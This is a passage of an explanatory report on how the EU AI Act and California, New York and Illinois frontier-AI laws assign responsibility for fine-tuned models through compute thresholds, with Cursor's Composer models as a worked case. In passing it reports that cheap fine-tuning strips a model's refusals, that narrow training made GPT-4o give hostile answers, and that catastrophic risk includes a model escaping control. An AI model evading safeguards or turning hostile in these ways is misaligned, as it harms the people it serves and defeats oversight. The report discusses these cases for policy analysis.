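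If the hospital continued pretraining on billions of tokens of biomedical research and then used RL to teach the model to plan laboratory work, it would be training abilities close to those the biology tests measure. It would then have to rerun those tests too, with the model's refusals removed.

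## Who answers for a fine-tuned model under EU law

A company that fine-tunes someone else's model can become legally responsible for the result under the EU's AI Act. This depends mainly on how much computation the fine-tuning took compared with the original training. Most fine-tuning runs, including the hospital's, are far too small to count, but Cursor's training of its Composer models was probably large enough.

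### General-purpose models, providers and systemic risk

The AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the products that contain them, which it calls AI systems. The rules for models have applied since 2 August 2025 and cover general-purpose models. The Act defines these as models that display "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products.

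This definition sets no compute threshold, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) add one. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier cost example used 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so even fairly small models can qualify. The threshold is only a guide, though. For example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that can only transcribe speech isn't general-purpose.

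The provider is the person or organization that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not the provider charges money, and wherever it is based. Uploading the weights to a public site or offering the model through an app can count as placing the model on the market.

Providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, inform companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties but not from the two that concern training data.

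Providers have stricter duties for models with systemic risk, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced ones. The law presumes that a model is this capable when its cumulative training computation exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and the Commission can designate models below that figure. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattacks. The provider can contest the classification by arguing that the model isn't among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards.

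### The one-third test

The AI Act mentions that fine-tuning can produce a new model, but doesn't specify when the company doing it becomes a provider. The European Commission's guidelines explain when it does. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

If the original provider trains its model further, or has someone else do so, the result is never a new model. The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to start with the large pretraining run and to include all the provider's later work on it, even after release. DeepSeek-R1 would then be a later stage of the model that began as DeepSeek-V3-Base. The provider must still keep its documentation up to date and, for a model with systemic risk, keep assessing the risks. In *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025),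 the law firm Orrick compares the final guidelines with an earlier draft and notes that the final text explicitly limits the compute test to other companies.

Such a company, a downstream modifier, becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats this as likely when

computation for the modification > ⅓ × training computation of the original model

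For full fine-tuning on a fixed dataset, the number of parameters cancels out, so the modifier has to train on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that means more than 5 trillion.

Modifiers don't always know how much computation the original took. If they can't be expected to know and can't estimate it, fixed thresholds apply:

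| Original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| General-purpose with systemic risk | ⅓ × 10²⁵ = 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Other general-purpose | ⅓ × 10²³ = 3.3 × 10²² FLOP |

These fixed thresholds are usually stricter than the ordinary test, because most models in each class took more computation than the minimum for that class. A third of the 8B model's computation is 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP, seven times the fixed threshold. A modifier therefore has a reason to find out how much computation the original model took. An estimate is enough if the modifier believes it is accurate to within 30 percent.

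A modifier that becomes a provider needs to document only its modification, and its copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the data it added. If the original model has systemic risk, however, the law presumes that the modified one does too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and meet all the duties for such models. The Commission's reason is that the original provider couldn't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

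### Which computation counts

The guidelines define training computation in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it is the computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. For a model that has systemic risk, or is being assessed for it, it is the cumulative total, which covers nearly everything that contributed to the model's capabilities.

| Computation | Part of the cumulative total? |
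|---|---|
| Training that produced the inherited weights | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including rejected samples | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the teacher used in distillation | No |
| Training a reward model | No |
| Evaluations and failed data experiments | No |

If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for every sample counts, because the developer needed all 100 to find those 10. By the same reasoning, the computation for the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning (RL) should count toward the cumulative total. It is less clear whether this computation "directly" contributes to weight updates, as the narrower definition requires.

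Excluding the teacher's training compute makes a large difference. Suppose a company generates answers with a teacher that has 32 billion active parameters, keeps one in ten, and fine-tunes the 8B model on the 1 billion tokens it kept. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, generating all 10 billion tokens takes 6.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and training the student takes another 4.8 × 10¹⁹. Even if both count, the total is about 350 times below the one-third threshold. The teacher's own training, which doesn't count, could have taken 10²⁴ FLOP or more. Distillation can therefore transfer abilities that took a great deal of compute to develop and still be a minor modification by this measure.

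If the student starts from random weights, the company has developed a new model rather than modified an existing one. That model is probably general-purpose if its own training took more than 10²³ FLOP.

### Small runs, hosted services and Composer

The following calculations illustrate the test and aren't legal findings. The earlier run on 10,000 examples took 4.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A third of the original model's training computation is 500,000 times that amount, and the fixed threshold used when the original's computation is unknown is about 70,000 times that amount. To exceed the one-third threshold in a single pass over the data, the company would need more than 5 billion examples of the same length.

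When a customer fine-tunes a model through the original developer's service, it isn't obvious who is modifying it. The customer chooses the data, but the developer runs the training and keeps the weights. In a footnote, the Commission says that control over the weights may be an important factor and that each case needs its own assessment. If the developer counts as the modifier, the fine-tuned version is still the same model, however much computation the fine-tuning used. The one-third test applies only if the customer counts as the modifier.

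Cursor downloaded Kimi K2.5, so it clearly controlled the weights. According to its own figures, Cursor trained Composer 2 with about 3 times as much computation as the original training run, and Composer 2.5 with 5.7 times as much, which is 9 and 17 times the threshold. Even if all of Cursor's training was RL and only the weight updates count, the conventional split still puts Composer 2's computation about equal to the original's, or three times the threshold. Cursor is therefore probably the provider of both Composer models.

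A coding model that follows written instructions, plans changes and explains its work probably counts as general-purpose. The guidelines exclude models that can perform only a narrow set of tasks, such as playing chess, but the Commission counts code as text, and such a coding model seems much more general than a chess program.

### Whether Composer passes 10²⁵ FLOP

The compute used to train the inherited weights counts toward the cumulative total, so Composer 2's total is about 4 times Kimi K2.5's and Composer 2.5's is about 6.7 times. Converting these ratios to FLOP requires knowing Kimi's training compute. Kimi has 32 billion active parameters, so each training token took about 6 × 32 billion = 1.92 × 10¹¹ FLOP. The guidelines give this formula only for dense models, but counting only the active parameters is reasonable for a mixture-of-experts model.

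From this, we can calculate how many tokens Kimi's training must have used for each total to reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The last column assumes that Cursor's ratios refer to GPU-hours, that all of Cursor's training was RL, and that its GPUs ran at 10 percent of peak speed, compared with 25 percent for Kimi's.

| Model | Tokens needed if the ratios are in FLOP | Tokens needed if they are in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
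| Composer 2 | 13 trillion | 24 trillion |
| Composer 2.5 | 7.8 trillion | 16 trillion |

The larger K2-Horizon models and DeepSeek's recent models were trained on 15 to 45 trillion tokens. If Kimi's training was in that range, Composer 2.5 very likely passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Composer 2 probably does too, but with less margin. At 15 trillion tokens, its total would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the allowed error of 30 percent could put it on either side of 10²⁵.

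Kimi itself would need to be trained on about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The law may therefore presume systemic risk for Composer 2.5 but not for the model it came from, which would give Cursor stricter duties than Moonshot. Cursor could argue that Composer isn't among the most advanced models. That argument gets easier to make over time, because the Commission expects the standard to rise as the best models improve.

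### Who is responsible below the threshold

If a modification is too small to make the modifier a provider, the guidelines don't specify who has to document it. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) concludes that the responsibility implicitly stays with the original provider. There may be an exception if the modifier places the modified model on the market under its own name.

The Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they changed. Orrick recommends contracts that require modifiers to report changes, allow audits, and cover any fines they cause. A commercial licence can include such terms, but an open-source provider that imposed them could lose its exemptions, which depend on letting people use, modify and share the model freely. A developer whose model has thousands of fine-tuned versions online also can't realistically document them all.

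The guidelines also don't say whether successive modifications by the same company count together. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total in case they do, but that wouldn't help if the modifications come from different companies. Suppose three companies in turn each add just under a third of all the computation behind the model they received. None of them reaches the one-third threshold, yet the final model has taken almost 2.4 times as much computation as the first, and 58 percent of it came after the original provider finished.

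### Why the Commission uses computation

The computation test could miss dangerous modifications and cover harmless ones, because computation doesn't measure how much a model has changed. Training on 6,000 examples of insecure code made GPT-4o give hostile answers to unrelated questions, and fine-tuning runs that cost a few dollars can remove most of a model's refusals. A company could also train a model on trillions of tokens of text much like the original training data and change its behaviour very little.

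The Commission acknowledges that computation is an imperfect proxy but considers it the most suitable one for now. Its main practical reason is that developers can estimate it fairly easily, before or after training. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* made the same point about the 10²³ threshold. The Commission also expects a modification above one third to involve a lot of new data, which matters for the copyright policy and the training summary.

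It made the threshold relative so that the test would treat large and small models equally. Training on a given dataset takes ten times as much computation for a model with ten times as many parameters, so a fixed threshold would apply to modifiers of large models much sooner. But the relative threshold depends on how long the original model was trained. A modifier can add 5 trillion tokens to a model trained on 15 trillion before reaching the threshold, but only 0.7 trillion to a model of the same size trained on 2 trillion. Springer and colleagues found that longer pretraining can make a model more sensitive to fine-tuning, so the more sensitive model may have the higher threshold.

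Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined the alternatives in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre. They conclude that experiments are needed to establish how computation relates to behavioural change. They also point out that this relationship differs between methods, since LoRA takes less computation than full fine-tuning, and that adding skills to a model is much harder than removing them.

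The study proposes two ways to measure the change directly. One gives each model a score for each of several broad capabilities and adds up the differences:

d = Σᵢ |C₀,ᵢ − Cᵢ|

Here C₀,ᵢ is the original model's level on capability i and Cᵢ is the modified model's. The other compares the two models' answers to individual multiple-choice questions and corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

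Suppose both models answer 70 percent of four-option questions correctly. If they were independent, they would both be right on 49 percent of questions (0.7 × 0.7) and choose the same wrong answer on 3 percent (0.3 × 0.3 / 3), for a total agreement of 52 percent. If they agree on 88 percent, κ is (0.88 − 0.52) / 0.48 = 0.75. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the capability scores because these depend less on the choice of questions. Neither measure would reliably detect a model that has become hostile but is as capable as before. The researchers recognize that tendencies can change while capabilities stay the same, and suggest adding tendencies to the comparison in future work. They leave the choice of threshold to policymakers.

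The objection is weaker because the one-third figure is not a strict rule. Under the guidelines, the legal question is whether the model has changed significantly, and computation is only an indicator. In principle, the Commission could treat a modification as significant if it used little computation but greatly increased systemic risk. But a company has little reason to check for such an increase if its computation is far below the threshold. The test is sensible for deciding who must document large amounts of new training data, but poor for deciding which fine-tuned models need safety tests.

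### The separate rule for high-risk systems

A company can also become responsible for an AI system, whatever happened to the model inside it. The AI Act classifies some systems as high-risk because of their purpose, such as those that rank job applicants, or because they are part of the safety of a regulated product. Under Article 25, another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it does any of three things:

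- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies an existing high-risk system.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in its initial assessment and either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes its intended purpose. The definition has no compute threshold, so a very small fine-tuning run can qualify. Changes from continued learning don't count if the provider planned, assessed and documented them in advance.

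Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a company that connects a general-purpose chat system to a tool that filters job applicants, using only a prompt template and no training. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system because it has given the system a new purpose. A harder case is a retailer that retrains its applicant-ranking model every so often on the past year's applications. The data are of the same kind as before, but the model's accuracy could shift between demographic groups, and it isn't clear when such a shift becomes a substantial modification. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification.

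The two sets of rules can lead to opposite results. A company that fine-tunes an 8B model on 10,000 past hiring decisions and sells it as a recruitment tool uses far too little compute to count as the provider of the model, but it would be the provider of a high-risk system. The system would have to meet requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight, which address some of the risks that the compute test misses.

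An organisation that keeps a modified model in-house may still have to follow the rules for models, because the Commission counts internal use as placing a model on the market if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights. If the hospital had fine-tuned its model enough to become a provider, it probably wouldn't have been exempt just because it used the model only for its own discharge notes.

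### Changes and enforcement in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the amendment postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment to 2 December 2027, and those for safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The law firm lists no change to the compute thresholds for models and still gives 10²³ FLOP as the figure for general-purpose models. It dates the guidelines to 2026, but the Commission's publication page gives 18 July 2025. The version that the Commission formally adopted in November 2025 has the same one-third test and fixed thresholds, according to BioDiritto's university summary, *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers*. The Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold through a delegated act and can revise the guidelines at any time.

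The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Cursor released both Composer models in 2026, so the extension doesn't cover them.

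The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information to providers on 24 August 2026. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, it also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other providers' models. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. The spokesman named OpenAI and Anthropic, which train their own models. No case against a company for modifying someone else's model is publicly known, so it remains uncertain how strictly the Commission will apply the one-third test.

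## How US laws count fine-tuning

The EU's one-third test compares the computation used for a modification with that used for the original training run, while California, New York and Illinois add the two together. If the total is more than 10²⁶ operations, the result is a "frontier model", and its developer has to publish safety information about it. This rule is clear when one company does all the training, but much less clear when one company fine-tunes another's model.

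### The total that makes a frontier model

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on January 1, 2027. Amendments in March 2026 brought it close to California's law. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* also takes effect in January 2027. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

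All three laws regulate foundation models, which they define as models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications the developer applies" to an earlier foundation model. A developer that pretrains with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and then uses 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning has therefore made a frontier model, although neither run exceeds the threshold alone. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reads the New York law the same way.

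The threshold is ten times the EU's figure for presuming systemic risk, so probably few models fine-tuned from open weights will reach it. Composer 2.5, for example, would pass it only if Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on at least 78 trillion tokens.

The three laws are much less detailed than the EU guidelines about which computation counts. Generating answers during RL is presumably part of the computing for RL, but the definitions don't mention it. Suppose pretraining took 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, updating the weights in RL took 2 × 10²⁵, and generating the answers took 2 × 10²⁵. The total is 9 × 10²⁵ if generating the answers doesn't count and 1.1 × 10²⁶ if it does. The definitions don't mention synthetic data or distillation either. New York's original act had a separate test for distilled models, but Cooley notes that the amendment removed it. A student model therefore seems to count only if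 its own training was large enough, however powerful its teacher was.

### Substantially modified versions

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives basic facts such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions.

Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must summarize their assessments of these risks, the results and the role of outside evaluators. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious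 crime or cyberattack without human oversight, or escaping control.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Large developers must register with the state | no | every two years | every year |
| Large developers need an independent audit | no | no | every year from 2028 |

None of the three laws defines a substantial modification. Large developers must explain in their frameworks (required in Illinois from 2028) how they decide when a model has changed enough to need a new report, so each company writes its own test. A test based on the model's behaviour would detect the broad effects of a small, harmful dataset better than a compute threshold would, but a company could also choose a very lax test. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but they don't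 need a framework, so they don't have to commit to a test in advance. Only large developers face civil penalties for missing reports, which are up to $1 million per violation in California and up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

Someone who downloads a frontier model and removes its refusals has none of these duties unless they are also a frontier developer. The original developer may still have to consider what such people will do. The laws define deployment to include making a model available for modification or copying, and catastrophic risk to include risks that the developer's deployment contributes to. A large developer that releases weights should therefore probably include fine-tuned copies in its risk assessment, as OpenAI did voluntarily for gpt-oss.

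### One model trained by two companies

If Company A trains a foundation model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and releases the weights, and an unrelated Company B fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10²⁵, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, so B's version is probably a frontier model. The definition includes the compute from the original training run and doesn't require the same company to have carried it out. The law firm Davis Polk also reads the threshold as a cumulative total, as does the Future of Privacy Forum in *California's SB 53*.

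But this frontier model may not have a frontier developer. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. A used 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and B used 2 × 10²⁵, so on the plainest reading neither qualifies. If A had done the fine-tuning too, it would have been a frontier developer, even though the final weights would be the same.

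B might qualify as a frontier developer if the computing power it "used" includes the computing power used to train the weights it downloaded. The wording gives this reading some support, because it refers to the technical specifications of a frontier model, and those include the original training run. But a hospital would then also be a frontier developer if it fine-tuned an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP on its discharge notes. That would conflict with SB 53's stated aim of "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier".

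Illinois defines a frontier developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets" the specifications, but omits the words about what that person has used. This makes it easier to attribute the whole total to B, but has the same awkward result for the hospital. The law firm Thompson Coburn advises in *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) that the act isn't aimed at the AI tools most businesses build or customize in-house.

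Two companies could also split a training run on purpose to stay under the threshold. The New York and Illinois laws partly protect against this by defining a "person" to include joint ventures and groups acting in concert. SB 53 has no such definition, and it combines a company with its affiliates only when counting revenue.

| Training | Frontier model? | Frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| A uses 9 × 10²⁵, then adds 2 × 10²⁵ itself | yes | A |
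| A uses 9 × 10²⁵, B independently adds 2 × 10²⁵ | probably | probably nobody |
| A and B plan the same two runs together | probably | A and B jointly in New York and Illinois, unclear in California |
| A uses 9 × 10²⁵, B adds 1.1 × 10²⁶ | yes | B |
| A uses 2 × 10²⁶, a hospital adds 10¹⁸ | yes | A, probably not the hospital |

These answers are based only on the laws' wording, and a court could reach different ones. New York's new oversight office can write rules to implement the act, so it may be able to clarify the point without new legislation.

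### The separate threshold in SB 1047

An earlier California bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047), had a more explicit rule for fine-tuned models. It would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of over $100 million. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of over $10 million, would have become the developer of a new regulated model. At the GPU prices assumed earlier, that much computation costs at least $36 million, so fine-tuning that met the compute threshold would usually have met the cost threshold too.

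A model produced by a smaller fine-tuning run would have counted as a derivative of the original. The original developer would have had to take reasonable care that neither its model nor the derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Someone would therefore have been responsible for every version of a regulated model. But developers of open-weight models would have found this duty hard to meet, since nobody has yet found safeguards that a determined person can't remove by fine-tuning. The bill probably wouldn't have resolved the two-company example either, because A's model was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so B wasn't fine-tuning a regulated model.

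Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 and then convened a group of experts to propose a policy framework, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 followed a year later and has no separate threshold for fine-tuned models.

### Whether 10²⁶ still identifies the most capable models

The threshold may already miss some of the most capable models. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on December 4, 2026, that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) reported in *backslashN's Shortform* that a later clarification on Twitter confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so adding post-training doesn't bring these models over the threshold.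 Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still have exceeded it.

A company remains a frontier developer if it has trained even one frontier model. But transparency reports are required only for frontier models, so Anthropic wouldn't have to publish a report for a model below the threshold, even if that model were among the best in the world.

Compute is still a practical measure because developers can estimate it before training starts, as the European Commission argues for its own test. A high threshold also exempts most small companies without anyone having to examine their models. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, how simple the test is, and whether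 outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does well on the first two criteria but worse on the third. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

Kaplan also attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, which is a problem for any fixed compute threshold. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations could match one that had taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ two years earlier. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would cover the later model, but also many more companies, probably including some that only fine-tune.

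One alternative is to measure pretraining loss. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss doesn't depend on RL. That makes it a poor measure for fine-tuned models. If two companies train the same base model with RL and only one version becomes good at hacking, the two models still have the same pretraining loss.

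Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would instead have each company log all its computation in GPU-hours and publish what share goes to making AI more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66 percent to 20 percent when a company slows down. They estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent, even if companies tried to cheat. Such a log would include fine-tuning no matter whose weights the company started from. But it would measure a company's effort to advance AI, not how dangerous a particular model is, so it couldn't replace safety tests.

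Two California bills introduced on December 7 would go further than SB 53. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *RTFB* that AB 1 would strengthen the existing law, and that SB 27 would limit the share of computation that companies can spend on AI research and development. He supports both bills but expects serious objections to SB 27's main provisions.

### Products fine-tuned from Chinese models

A separate proposal in Congress would regulate models by where they come from. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. They warn in the foreword that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin.

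Many of these products are fine-tuned or otherwise customized. Airbnb runs its own versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on US servers, where they help with about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimates that replacing one model could take six months. The committees also investigated Anysphere, the company behind Cursor.

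The chairmen recommend barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open-weight models (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Their reasoning implies that a ban should include fine-tuned versions. Otherwise, a contractor could avoid the ban by fine-tuning a model for a few dollars.

Such a ban would still need a rule for heavily modified models. Composer 2.5 started from Chinese weights, but Cursor says the Kimi models accounted for only 15 percent of the compute. A model distilled from a Chinese model may contain none of the original's weights and still have learned much of its behaviour. A ban on all models derived from Chinese ones would be simpler to write than one with a compute cut-off, but someone would have to trace where each model came from. A model's origin also doesn't reliably predict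 its behaviour, because even a short fine-tuning run can change how it behaves.

### Federal law and preemption

The House report's recommendations have no legal force, and Congress hasn't passed a law that replaces the three state laws. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would create a federal framework and, for three years after enactment, block state and local laws that specifically regulate AI model development. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody has formally introduced it.

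If Congress passed the draft as written, the new law could block much of what SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act require. SB 53 provides that it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. All three laws allow state agencies to accept compliance with a suitable federal standard for reporting incidents, so a federal law could replace some of the state requirements without preempting them.
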